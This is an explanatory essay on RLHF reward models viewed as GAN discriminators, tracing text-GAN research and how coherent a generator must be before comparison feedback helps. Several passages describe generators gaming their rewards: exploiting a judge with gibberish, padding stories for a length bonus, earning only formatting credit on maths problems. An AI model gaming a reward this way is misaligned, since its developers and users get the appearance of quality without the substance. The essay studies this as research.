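# Human preference feedback as the discriminator for text generators

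## The claim and the terms it rests on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices between alternative outputs. OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT and then ChatGPT in 2022, and other developers of chat assistants followed. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are an older family of methods in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell genuine examples from a model's imitations, and the model trains against it. According to one account of how language models improve, an automated discriminator can improve a text generator until it writes coherently, and human preference feedback then takes over the discriminator's role. If that is right, the people who compared a model's outputs largely determine how good the finished model is and which biases it has.

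### Training a text generator today

Developers build a text generator, the model that writes the text, in three stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Papers on reinforcement learning call this model the policy.

During pretraining, the generator learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text, most of it from the web. It writes by picking a probable next token, adding it to the text and repeating. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a passage rather than answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for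 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that had also gone through the later training stages, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but changes the training text. Developers write or collect example answers (demonstrations), format them as a user's question followed by an assistant's reply, and train the generator to predict the reply. This teaches it to answer in the expected format. But the objective still scores each token separately and treats the demonstration as the only right continuation. It doesn't rank one good answer above another or identify answers to avoid.

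Reinforcement learning works on whole outputs. The generator produces its own answers, a judge scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring answers more probable. The judge can be a person, a discriminator, a reward model or another language model. It can also be an automatic check, such as a unit test for code, and researchers then call the score a verifiable reward.

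In RLHF the judge is a reward model. To build it, developers first have raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They then train the reward model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one, usually by adding an output layer that returns a single number to a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Finally, the generator answers another set of prompts, and reinforcement learning trains it to earn higher scores from the reward model. Raters don't need to mark on a consistent scale, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), because only the difference between two rewards matters. By Lambert's count, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT's reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

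A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for its raters, so a generator can produce outputs that score well but read badly. Overoptimization, or reward hacking, occurs when the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Developers guard against it with a KL penalty, which lowers the generator's reward as it drifts from the reference model, a copy of the generator from before reinforcement learning. KL, or Kullback-Leibler, divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Many developers also train the reward model once and then keep it fixed, which makes it a frozen judge. A co-trained judge keeps learning from the generator's new outputs, which RLHF also allows if developers collect new comparisons and update the reward model between rounds.

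Training recipes have grown since 2022. Lambert describes the Tülu 3 recipe as fine-tuning on about a million mostly synthetic examples, then training on about a million preference pairs, then a short run of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. Training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, used preference reward models only at the end, after a large run on verifiable rewards. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and distilling them into one. RLHF remains one component among several in these recipes, and Lambert credits it mainly with style and with "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify".

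### Generators and discriminators

A GAN consists of two competing networks: a generator that produces samples and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from genuine ones, such as photographs or sentences that people wrote. The generator then trains to raise the discriminator's estimate that its samples are genuine, the discriminator retrains on the improved samples, and the cycle repeats, ideally until the discriminator can do no better than guess. This training requires a collection of genuine samples but no human ratings. Because the discriminator trains alongside the generator, its standard can rise as the generator improves.

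Applying this design to text brought it close to reinforcement learning. Tokens are discrete, so the discriminator's gradients cannot pass back through them to the generator as they can through the pixels of an image. Researchers therefore turned the discriminator's output into a score and trained the generator on it by trial and error. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) calls the discriminator's output a "reward", explicitly by analogy with reinforcement learning.

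Finn and colleagues showed in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) that certain methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, are mathematically equivalent to GANs. The result requires that the probability of each sample under the generator can be computed and that the discriminator receives it. Language models meet the first condition, since they compute a probability for every token. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) states the correspondence in the terms that later writers use, with the reward function as the discriminator and the policy as the generator. Both papers, though, derive the reward from examples of an expert's behaviour. A rater who picks the better of two outputs supplies a different kind of information, and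 the equivalence does not automatically extend to that case.

### The origin of the analogy

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes on machine learning, took the step from learned rewards to human comparisons. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* grew out of an attempt, between November 2019 and January 2020, to get better folk tunes out of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Gwern objects that next-token prediction trains a generator to imitate the bad text in a corpus along with the good. The generator is also never trained on its own completions, so it can't recover from mistakes and tends to fall into repetition. Trial and error on whole outputs might fix this, but it takes millions of ratings, more than anyone has the patience to give. Gwern proposes having people make some thousands of choices, training a second network to predict those choices, and using that network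 to rate the millions of samples. Gwern compares this arrangement to a GAN, with "agent=Generator, reward model=Discriminator".

The two systems also fail in similar ways. A generator can permanently defeat a discriminator, and an agent can fool a reward model. Gwern proposes showing people the outputs that fooled the reward model, collecting their ratings and retraining it, so that the reward model is trained alongside the agent on a slow cycle.

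Another proposal in the essay comes very close to the claim. To save on ratings, Gwern suggests first training the reward model on pairs that match a real tune with a weak generator's output, always labelling the real tune as the winner. A reward model trained only on such pairs is effectively a discriminator. Human raters are needed only after the model has learned the easy distinctions.

Gwern also doubted that the parallel was good news. Image GAN discriminators can be highly accurate on their training examples but no better than chance on real images held back from training, which suggests that they memorise examples rather than learn a general measure of quality. A reward model trained on a small, fixed set of comparison pairs might also memorise them.

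Other writers have since adopted the mapping. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, write that the preference model, their name for the reward model, acts as a discriminator does in a GAN. They conclude, citing experience with GANs, that it should be larger than the generator, though they built their own preference model on the generator's base, at the same size. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, include a table that pairs the policy with the generator and the reward model with the discriminator. They distinguish the usual reward model, which is frozen, from a discriminator, which keeps changing with the generator.

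Gwern also compares the reward model to the "critic" of actor-critic methods, but in the common form of RLHF the two are separate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the language model as the actor, the reward model as the part that scores the finished answer, and the critic as usually an extra output on the generator that predicts what reward to expect from the text so far. The critic steadies the training but does not determine what counts as good, so only the reward model is a candidate for the discriminator's role.

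The other half of the claim, about coherence, comes from a discussion on LessWrong, a forum with a strong focus on AI. The post *Planning in LLMs* compares language models with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game without imitating human games. It asks whether a language model could also start from nothing and learn from judgements alone. It suggests that human raters could not manage this, because early in training they would have to rank gibberish, but that another language model might. Gwern replied that a language model might well be able to do it, and that people probably could too, at painful expense. The problem, in Gwern's view, was that the learner would find some peculiar gibberish that the judge happened to score highly, and would learn almost nothing else.

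The author then tried a small test with three strings, each made of ten tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary. One began "AAF disposal catches smells interrogation". The author was able to rank the strings by coherence and asked ChatGPT to do the same. ChatGPT at first declined because all three were incoherent. When asked instead how close each came to being coherent, it chose the same best string as the author but swapped the other two. In two further runs with the strings renumbered, it matched the author's order exactly. Three strings and one human ranking are weak evidence that a judge could guide training from such a start, but they do suggest that coherence comes in degrees, so the claim needs a threshold. A workable threshold is text readable and connected enough that a person can say which of two outputs is better, and why. The random strings fall short of this because a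 person can roughly rank them but can hardly explain the ranking.

The thread then turned to generative adversarial networks (GANs) for text. The author cited a paper arguing that GANs are unnecessary for language, because making text hard to distinguish from real text amounts to maximising its likelihood, which next-token prediction already does. Gwern did not accept that the two are equivalent, but agreed that GANs for sequences had never worked, and suspected that inefficient reinforcement learning and very small models were the causes. Gwern thought next-token prediction was so efficient that adversarial training belonged in an extra phase at the end, to refine a standard language model. As far as Gwern knew, nobody had tried this, unless preference learning is read as actor-critic reinforcement learning, and that in turn as a GAN.

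### Four premises

That remark gives preference training the place of a late adversarial phase. It does not give a discriminator the work of the early phase, which Gwern leaves to next-token prediction. The full claim goes further than either the essay or the thread, and it has four premises:

1. An automated discriminator supplies the training signal until the generator's text is coherent.
2. Once the text is coherent, the discriminator has little left to teach.
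3. Human preference then does the same job.
4. The human signal therefore fixes the quality and the biases of the final model.

Evidence against premise 1 would include coherent text from generators that never trained against a discriminator, or a record of discriminators failing to get untrained generators to produce coherent text. Pretraining uses no discriminator. A defender can answer that next-token prediction does the same job, but Gwern disputed that equivalence. The premise therefore depends as much on what a discriminator measures as on who used one.

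A discriminator would be strong evidence against premise 2 if it could still separate fluent machine text from human text, and if training on its scores produced text that readers find better. Detection alone would not be enough, because the discriminator might rely on a trivial difference, such as how often semicolons appear, and a generator that learned to remove that difference would write no better.

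Premise 3 depends on what "the same job" means. On the weaker reading, a discriminator's score and a reward model's score can enter the same algorithm at the same point, as the table from Chi and colleagues already shows. On the stronger reading, both models push the generator towards the same kind of text. Systematic disagreement between them would refute the stronger reading. For instance, raters might regularly choose a machine's answer over one that a person wrote, whereas a discriminator has to favour the person's. It would also matter if the two models failed in different ways when the generator was optimised against them.

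Premise 4 could hold even if the others failed, because a late signal may shape a model whatever came before it. Evidence against it would include models whose quality follows their pretraining or their verifiable rewards, and biases that are present before anyone has compared two outputs. Lambert gives a hint in each direction. He writes that base models determine "the vast majority of the potential of a final model", but the second version of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, averaged 48 on a set of benchmarks, up from 35 for the first, after its developers updated only the training that follows pretraining. That gain may not be due to the raters, since the later stages can also include demonstrations and automatic checks. An experiment to test the premise has to change only the human comparisons, or replace the raters with another judge, and measure the effect on the finished model.

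## What a trained discriminator measures, and why it did not teach models to write

Under Premise 1, the discriminator guides the early part of training, from random tokens to coherent text. Between 2016 and 2021, several research groups trained text generators against discriminators. Their models were tiny by later standards, but the results bear directly on the premise, and the mathematics of the discriminator explains much of what went wrong.

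### The best possible discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up the contest around a single quantity. Let p(x) be the probability that a person writes text x, and q(x) the probability that the generator does. D(x) is the discriminator's output, an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that x is human. The quantity is:

V = (average of log D(x) over human texts) + (average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated texts)

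The discriminator is trained to make V large by outputting values near 1 for human texts and near 0 for generated ones, while the generator is trained to make V small.

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator follows from a line of calculus. Each text x contributes p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. A flexible enough discriminator can set D(x) separately for every text, so it does best where the slope of that expression is zero, which is where p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)). Solving for D(x) gives:

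D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Suppose that people only ever write three sentences, and that a generator has learned to write two of them:

| Sentence | People (p) | Generator (q) | Best discriminator (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rained all day. | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| The bus was late. | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Her violin needs new strings. | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

People write the rain sentence most often, but it gets the lowest score because the generator overproduces it. The discriminator measures how often people write a text relative to how often this generator does, not how good or even how typical the text is.

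The violin sentence gets the highest possible score, but the generator learns only from texts it has sampled, and it never samples this one. Its samples score 0.43 on average, so training makes the bus sentence, which scores above that, more likely and the rain sentence less likely. If the discriminator retrains too, the process stops when the generator writes about rain 62.5% of the time and about buses 37.5% of the time. Both sentences then score 0.44, so training no longer favors either one. The violin sentence is still missing, which is a small case of mode collapse. Real generators give every sentence some probability, but they can't learn from a sentence too improbable to turn up during training.

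Next-token prediction avoids the problem because its examples come from people. One example in five would be the violin sentence, and each one would raise that sentence's probability. Next-token prediction is a form of likelihood training, which makes the training examples as probable as possible. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain that the penalty in likelihood training grows without limit when a model gives almost no probability to something in the data, but is very small when the model produces things that never occur in the data. A model trained this way therefore tends to cover everything in the data and also write some nonsense, which is one reason researchers hoped that a discriminator would help.

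Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against the best discriminator, V reaches its minimum only when q equals p. The discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every text. They also proved that training reaches this minimum if both networks are flexible enough, the discriminator reaches its best form at every step, and each update changes the generator's probabilities directly. In practice, each update changes a network's parameters instead, so the proof does not apply.

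A real discriminator also trains on a finite set of examples. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) shows that for continuous data, such as images, finite sets of genuine and generated examples will share no members, even if p and q are identical. A discriminator that trains for long enough can memorise the two sets and so separate them perfectly, even when p and q are identical and the formula gives an output of 1/2 everywhere.

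### When every sample fails

An untrained generator produces strings that nobody would write. Since p(x) is effectively zero for these strings, the best discriminator scores them all near 0. A string with one wrong word and a string of pure noise both score 0 if people never write either. When every sample has the same score, the generator has no direction in which to improve.

Goodfellow and colleagues noticed this problem in their original paper. Early in training, the discriminator rejects samples with high confidence, and the generator's part of V becomes nearly flat. They suggested training the generator to raise log D(x) instead, which gives a larger gradient when D(x) is small. Arjovsky and Bottou later proved that if the real and generated data don't overlap, a perfect discriminator exists, and its output is constant around every sample. As a trained discriminator approaches this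 perfect one, the generator's gradient under the original objective approaches zero. They also trained an image GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, froze the generator each time and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminators reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator whose samples already looked good.

Their proofs cover continuous data, whereas a language model gives every string some probability, so human and generated text always overlap in a strict sense. That overlap helps little in practice at the start of training. The news corpus in many of these experiments has a vocabulary of about 5,700 words, which allows roughly 10^75 strings of twenty words. A generator that picks words at random will not, in practice, produce an English sentence.

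### SeqGAN

A text generator also can't use the gradients that guide slight changes to an image generator's output. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that a slight change to a word makes little sense, because the vocabulary probably has no word at the slightly changed position. The paper instead uses a policy gradient, which raises the probability of the sampled words in proportion to the discriminator's score.

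A discriminator that reads finished texts gives one score for the whole sequence, which doesn't show which words earned it. SeqGAN estimates a score for each word by trying out endings. The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the generator on human text by next-token prediction.
2. Sample texts from the generator and train the discriminator to tell them from human texts.
3. Have the generator write a new text. After each word, complete the text several times at random, score the completions with the discriminator and take the average as that word's reward.
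4. Update the generator with a policy gradient on those rewards.
5. Sample fresh texts, mix them with an equal number of human ones, and retrain the discriminator.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the results stop improving.

For the main test, Yu and colleagues used a small network with random weights to generate 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens each. Because they knew the probability that this network assigned to any sequence, they could score a generator's output exactly, with lower scores being better. Random tokens scored 10.31, a generator trained only by next-token prediction scored 9.04, and SeqGAN scored 8.74. About four fifths of the improvement over random tokens therefore came before adversarial training began.

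Seventy experts on Chinese poetry also judged 60 short poems: 20 by SeqGAN, 20 by a generator trained by next-token prediction, and 20 by humans. The experts took 54% of SeqGAN's poems for human work, compared with 42% of the other generator's and 60% of the real poems. This is some of the best evidence for text GANs because it comes from readers. But the poems were twenty characters long, and the generator had already learned from human poems before the discriminator was used to improve it.

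The balance between the two networks was easy to upset. When Yu and colleagues updated the generator many times for each discriminator update, the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading.

### Quality and variety across temperatures

SeqGAN's test on artificial data measured only how probable each output was, so a generator that wrote the same likely sequence every time would get an excellent score. This flaw affected much of the work that followed. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed how much it mattered by changing the sampling temperature. The lower the temperature, the more a model favors its most probable tokens. At temperature 0, the paper's next-token model wrote the same sentence about a company's share price over and over.

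On SeqGAN's artificial task, where lower scores are better, the best of the four published GANs in the comparison scored 6.91. A next-token model scored 9.40 at the normal temperature of 1. Without further training, it scored 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 at almost 0. A model could therefore score well on this test just by making its output less varied.

Caccia and colleagues therefore sampled from each model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against variety. One model beats another outright if it has better quality at every level of variety. To give GANs a fair chance, they built their own from the features that earlier papers had found useful, including next-token pretraining, and searched 300 configurations. The next-token model used the same code with adversarial training switched off, and they gave it a sixth as many trials.

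The next-token model beat every GAN trained with reinforcement learning, at every level of variety, on both artificial data and news sentences. One related method that avoids reinforcement learning matched it on the artificial data, but its algorithm is much more complicated. On the news sentences, one measure was the share of five-word runs in a model's output that also occur in real text. The next-token model at temperature 0.8 did better on this measure, scoring 0.32 against 0.27 for LeakGAN, one of the stronger GANs. Its outputs were also more varied. When the same measure compares a model's outputs with each other, a lower score means more variety, and the next-token model scored 0.41 against LeakGAN's 0.51.

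Two other findings are relevant to premise 1. The best GANs had long pretraining and the smallest learning rates, so adversarial training changed them little. The variety of a generator's output also dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training started. SeqGAN's success with the poetry experts may have come partly from such a drop. Yu and colleagues did not rule this out, because they did not compare SeqGAN with a next-token model at a lower temperature.

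The measures were crude. Caccia and colleagues adjusted a next-token model until its overlap score matched that of real text, but its sentences still lacked overall sense. GANs did worse than next-token prediction in their comparison, but neither method produced coherent writing at that model size.

### Training without pretraining

Every system so far began with next-token prediction, so none of them was a test of whether a discriminator could train a generator from scratch. DeepMind researchers tested this in *Training language GANs from Scratch* with a model called ScratchGAN. Its discriminator scored the text after every word rather than only at the end, so the generator could be rewarded for a plausible opening even if the rest was nonsense. The researchers also used large batches of samples to average out noise, and regularised the discriminator to stop it from memorising the training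 text.

At the start of training, ScratchGAN produced strings of unrelated words such as "kicking firm transparency accommodation Tim earnings". By the end it produced recognisable sentences that weren't quite coherent, one of which included the clause "our families are coming from a friend of a family". The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. On the news corpus, a random model scored 5,725, ScratchGAN scored 154 and a next-token model of similar design scored 42. Next-token models are trained to minimise perplexity, so the measure favours them, but the gap is wide.

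ScratchGAN did slightly better on another measure, which turns sentences into vectors and compares the distribution of generated sentences with that of real ones. The researchers took this as a sign of better overall consistency. However, they had picked the best version of ScratchGAN by that measure and the best next-token model by perplexity, so a small advantage is not surprising. ScratchGAN also started with word vectors that another method had learned from text, which gave it some information about which words are related.

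ScratchGAN disproves the strongest objection to premise 1, which is that a discriminator can't get a generator beyond random noise at all. It is debatable whether its sentences are coherent. A reader could often say which of two was less garbled, but would struggle to compare them on anything else. Each sample was also a single sentence of at most 50 tokens, and next-token prediction could match or beat ScratchGAN on most measures with less trouble.

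### Explanations for the failure

Sparse reward is one explanation. *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to the discriminator giving a whole sequence a single score, which hardly helps the generator work out what to change. The ScratchGAN results partly support this, since its developers report that a generator rewarded only at the end of a sentence would get no signal early in training. But when they added their techniques one at a time, larger batches brought the greatest improvement, which suggests that noisy updates were also a problem. Sparse reward does not always prevent learning. The reward model in RLHF also usually gives one score per answer, though the generator it trains can already write.

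Unstable training may be another reason discriminators did not teach models to write, but it can't be the whole explanation. The survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) describes text GANs as less stable than ordinary language models and extremely sensitive to their random starting point and settings. Scialom and colleagues add that the reward keeps changing, because the discriminator retrains while the generator is learning from it. But when ScratchGAN was trained from 50 random starting points, none of the runs collapsed or diverged, and it still fell well short of next-token prediction on perplexity.

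Scialom and colleagues avoided both problems by using the discriminator to help choose words during generation, rather than using its score as a reward. Their method, SelfGAN, then trains the generator on the resulting texts with ordinary next-token prediction. They report better automatic scores than plain next-token training on summarising news and writing questions.

Gwern suspected that text GANs were too small, since image GANs had also looked hopeless until researchers trained them at scale. The text models were indeed small. ScratchGAN, for example, was a recurrent network trained on one graphics processor for one to five days. But the next-token models in the same comparisons were small too, and they did better. Lack of scale can explain why all the text was poor, but it can explain why the GANs did worse only if training with a discriminator benefits more from scale than next-token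 prediction does.

Wu, Li and Yu (2021) tested part of this idea in *TextGAIL*. Their generator was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and their discriminator was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model of about the same size. Using these models in earlier adversarial methods did not work because the updates were too noisy. They switched to PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, and had the discriminator compare each generated text with a human one for the same prompt. They also mixed human texts into the generator's training, starting at 30% and reducing the share later.

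Crowd workers then compared TextGAIL's text with that of GPT-2 after ordinary fine-tuning, making 500 judgements per task. Each model won 44% of the comparisons when writing news sentences without a prompt. TextGAIL won 60% to 35% when building a sentence from given words, and 61% to 23% when continuing a short story. Larger models with a better algorithm did make a discriminator useful, at least where a prompt gave it something to check the text against. But GPT-2 could write before the experiment began, so the result is little evidence about premise 1. It is evidence against premise 2, that a discriminator has little left to teach a model that can already write.

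The last explanation, that adversarial training adds nothing to likelihood training, is based on an identity in *Training language GANs from Scratch*. If each sampled text earns a reward of p(x)/q(x), the average policy-gradient update is the same as the update from next-token prediction on human text. The best possible discriminator, D, supplies this reward as D(x)/(1 − D(x)).

In the three-sentence example, the reward would be 0.625 for the rain sentence and 1.5 for the bus sentence. The generator samples them 80% and 20% of the time, so their total weights in the update are 0.5 and 0.3, matching how often people write them. The violin sentence should have a weight of 0.2, but it has none because the generator never samples it. If its probability were one in ten thousand, it would get a reward of 2,000 about once in every ten thousand samples. The average update would be right, but the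 generator could train for a long time without ever sampling the sentence. Next-token prediction produces the same average update using the examples of the sentence already in the corpus.

The identity holds only for that one reward and a perfect discriminator. ScratchGAN's reward was 2D(x) − 1, which can't go above 1, and its developers hoped that a learned discriminator would also give useful scores to texts unlike any in the training data. Gwern doubted the equivalence because image GANs seemed to behave qualitatively differently from likelihood methods, and argued that anything can be made equivalent to anything at a high enough level of abstraction. The mathematics partly supports Gwern's doubts. Likelihood training and the original GAN objective have the same ideal end point, where q equals p, but no real model reaches it, and the two penalise different errors along the way.

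There is also direct evidence that a discriminator can find errors that likelihood training leaves behind. *A Discriminator Improves Unconditional Text Generation without Updating the Generator* (2020) describes a method that keeps a next-token model unchanged and discards the samples that a discriminator rates as probably machine-made. According to its abstract, the remaining samples improved in quality and variety at the same time, across a range of temperatures. So the claim that discriminators add nothing is too strong. The identity better supports the narrower claim that a generator doesn't need a discriminator to learn from human text.

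A judge can also be trained on coherence. In *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected that existing discriminators were black boxes that gave no feedback on particular features of the language. They trained two judges on hotel and restaurant reviews, one for whole paragraphs and one for neighbouring sentences. The bad examples were mismatched or shuffled human text. After "Once you get there you are greeted by the staff", for example, "They explain everything to you" fits and "You explain everything to them" does not. They report that training a generator on the two scores improved its reviews. Neither judge was a discriminator in the usual sense, because neither had to tell human text from the generator's. The generator had again learned to write by next-token prediction first.

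### What did produce coherent text

Coherent text came from next-token prediction with larger models and more data. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that large pretrained models such as GPT-2 had greatly improved the text produced by likelihood training and widened its lead over GANs. Part of the reason is that next-token prediction gives a strong training signal at the start of training, when a discriminator's is weakest. The model is shown the right next token at every position of every human sentence, and the correction is largest when its prediction is worst, so it can learn before it has generated a good sentence itself.

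Premise 1 is therefore historically wrong, because a discriminator did not supply the signal that made language models coherent. A defender can still cite the identity to argue that next-token prediction does a discriminator's work by other means, but that version of the premise involves no discriminator. By 2021, even researchers still working on text GANs had stopped using a discriminator to teach writing from scratch. TextGAIL started from GPT-2, and SelfGAN started from T5, another pretrained language model.

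## How coherent text must be before comparisons help

Next-token prediction made generators coherent, and the claim is that human comparisons take over from there. This assumes that comparisons are of little use before that point. Whether that is true depends on what "coherent" means, what the judge has to decide, and whose text the judge reads.

### Three senses of coherence

Suppose someone asks a generator how to stop a tap from dripping. Its output can be coherent in up to three senses:

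| Output | Grammatical | Connected | Addresses the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washer the drip until of turning blue. | No | No | No |
| The tap is in the kitchen. Nobody has voted for it since May. | Yes | No | No |
| Early taps were brass. Later ones had chrome plating, which doesn't tarnish. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Turn off the water, unscrew the handle and replace the washer. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

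A rater can say which of two outputs is closer to English even if neither is coherent in any of these senses. To judge which is better worded, the rater needs grammatical sentences. To judge which of two stories is better, the rater needs connected passages, because a plot runs across sentences. To judge which answer is more helpful or accurate, the rater needs two outputs that address the request. If only one does, the rater will choose it, and the choice will show only that it addressed the request.

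Developers of chat assistants mostly want to know which answer is more helpful, so the answers they compare need the most demanding kind of coherence. Answers from base models often lack it, which is one reason to fine-tune a model on demonstrations before collecting comparisons.

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) instructed an AI judge to follow a similar order. The judge should pick the more coherent of two continuations, and consider factual accuracy and other qualities only if both are coherent. But before further training, their smaller judge tended to choose continuations that felt complete over ones that fitted the preceding text.

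A generator doesn't necessarily acquire the three kinds in order. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge score small models' stories from 0 to 3 on readability, narrative coherence and creativity. Readability was the hardest. Even their most heavily pretrained model rarely scored 2 on it, though it did much better on the other two. A score of 2 may not mean the same on each scale, but readers can often follow a story despite bad grammar.

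### The cost of comparing gibberish

Suppose one output in 1,000 is readable and raters see random pairs. The chance that both outputs are unreadable is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%, so about 0.2% of pairs contain a readable output. Out of 60,000 comparisons, about 120 are useful. If each comparison takes half a minute, the raters work for 500 hours, or more than four hours for each useful comparison.

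Even those 120 teach the reward model very little. In nearly all of them the other output is gibberish, so the reward model learns only that readable text beats gibberish. Gwern's proposal to pair real examples with a weak generator's output would teach it that without any raters. To learn what people prefer among readable texts, it needs pairs in which both outputs are readable, and these are much rarer:

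| Share of outputs that are readable | Pairs with at least one readable output, out of 60,000 | Pairs with two readable outputs, out of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 120 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 1,194 | 6 |
| 10% | 11,400 | 600 |
| 50% | 45,000 | 15,000 |
| 90% | 59,400 | 48,600 |

As the generator improves, people waste less effort comparing incoherent text, and this decline is steady, with no sudden change. The first RLHF experiments on language models avoided most of this wasted effort by starting from pretrained models.

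Instead of showing raters random pairs, developers could generate thousands of outputs, which takes little compute, and use a language model to select the readable ones. But they would then already have a model trained on the language, and could train the generator on the same text.

### Could a judge rank gibberish?

The calculation treats every unreadable output as equally worthless. That may be wrong, because in the LessWrong thread on learning language from nothing, both the thread's author and ChatGPT could rank strings of random tokens by how close they were to English. If a judge can do this reliably, comparing two unreadable strings still provides some information, and a generator could in principle improve from the start.

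Gwern was not surprised that the strings could be ranked. An algorithm had chosen GPT-2's tokens by compressing a large body of English text, so many tokens are whole words or common parts of words. This made the strings closer to English than random letters would have been.

Gwern mainly objected that a generator trained this way would exploit the judge rather than learn the language. DeepMind's Go programs could learn by playing themselves because the rules of Go give the right result for any game, however strange the moves. A language model used as a judge has no such rules. Its scores are unreliable on strings unlike its training data, and an untrained generator produces almost only such strings. The thread's author agreed that exploitation was the likely outcome. With about 50,000 tokens to choose from at each step, a generator has far more ways to trick the judge than to learn the language.

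The author hoped that precautions like those used in RLHF might help. The usual precaution is a KL penalty, which works when the reference model produces good text. But when the generator starts from random weights, the reference model produces noise.

Tan and colleagues accidentally illustrated the risk when they trained one generator on its own outputs without a judge, and it collapsed into meaningless strings of words and symbols. An AI judge then gave it 99.5 out of 100 for safety, the highest score in the comparison, although it won only 2% of quality comparisons against the model it started from. A generator trained only on that safety score could therefore do extremely well without writing a sentence. This case was not reward hacking, because the generator was not trained to raise the score.

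### Feedback on weak generators

Mayer Martins and colleagues tested more directly how much pretraining a generator needs before feedback helps. They trained a small GPT-2 model on a corpus of 100 million words, designed to be comparable to what a child hears, and saved copies during training. Six of these copies, which had read between 20 million and 900 million words counting repeats, each wrote 331,200 continuations of the same fairy-tale opening. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finished chat model from Meta, gave each continuation three marks. The generator's training reward was the sum of these marks plus a bonus for length.

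The copy trained on 20 million words learned to write longer stories, but they still scored almost zero. The copies trained on 90 million and 200 million words improved the most. The copy trained on 900 million words ended with the highest score but improved less because it had started higher. Mayer Martins and colleagues put the threshold between 20 million and 50 million words.

The formula for the reward helps explain the weakest copy's behaviour. Leaving out the KL penalty, it was:

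reward = (total marks / 9 + 0.4 × length / 100) / 1.4

About 28 extra words therefore added as much to the generator's reward as one extra mark from the judge. A generator that can't yet earn marks learns to add words instead. This is a mild version of what Gwern predicted, although here the generator exploited the length bonus rather than the judge.

Above the threshold, feedback required little text. After training on the judge's scores, the copy pretrained on 90 million words scored higher than the copy pretrained on 500 million had before such training. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that feedback with one million words of input improved a copy as much as 410 million more words of pretraining. But the feedback stage took 20 GPU hours per copy, while pretraining on all 900 million words took less than 10. If people had scored the stories at half a minute each, the scoring for a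 single copy would have taken them 2,760 hours.

The same judge both trained and graded these generators, so some of the gain may come from learning that judge's preferences. There is a little independent evidence of improvement, as the 900-million-word copy's score rose from 30.3% to 33.1% on a benchmark that tests whether a model keeps track of objects in a text.

The threshold is different for other tasks and judges. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. Their judge was an automatic check that compared the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, plus a small reward for correct formatting. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a copy trained on 4 billion tokens from about 2% to about 18% on school-level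 problems. These early copies could not reliably follow a request to answer a question, and needed eight worked examples in the prompt to show what they could do. This kind of feedback therefore did not require coherence in the third sense.

But before 10 billion tokens, some runs failed and others succeeded, depending only on the random seed. In one failed run, the reward on held-out problems reached 10%, all of it for formatting. Like the weakest storyteller, the generator had learned to earn the part of the reward that didn't require doing the task.

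An automatic check can be useful at a much higher failure rate than a human rater can. Bansal and colleagues had the generator try each problem 32 times. If every attempt has a 2% chance of success, 48% of problems will get at least one correct answer, and the generator can learn from the difference between that answer and the failures. If the chance is 0.1%, only 3% of problems will get one. But in a separate test on problems that the model rarely solved, 64 attempts per problem led to about the same final accuracy as 5.

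Reinforcement learning helped less on harder, competition-style problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the pretraining made it much more effective, but making the model four times larger did not.

### Judging text that already exists

In all these experiments, the judge scored the generator's own outputs. A judge can also score the text the generator learns from, which is readable from the start.

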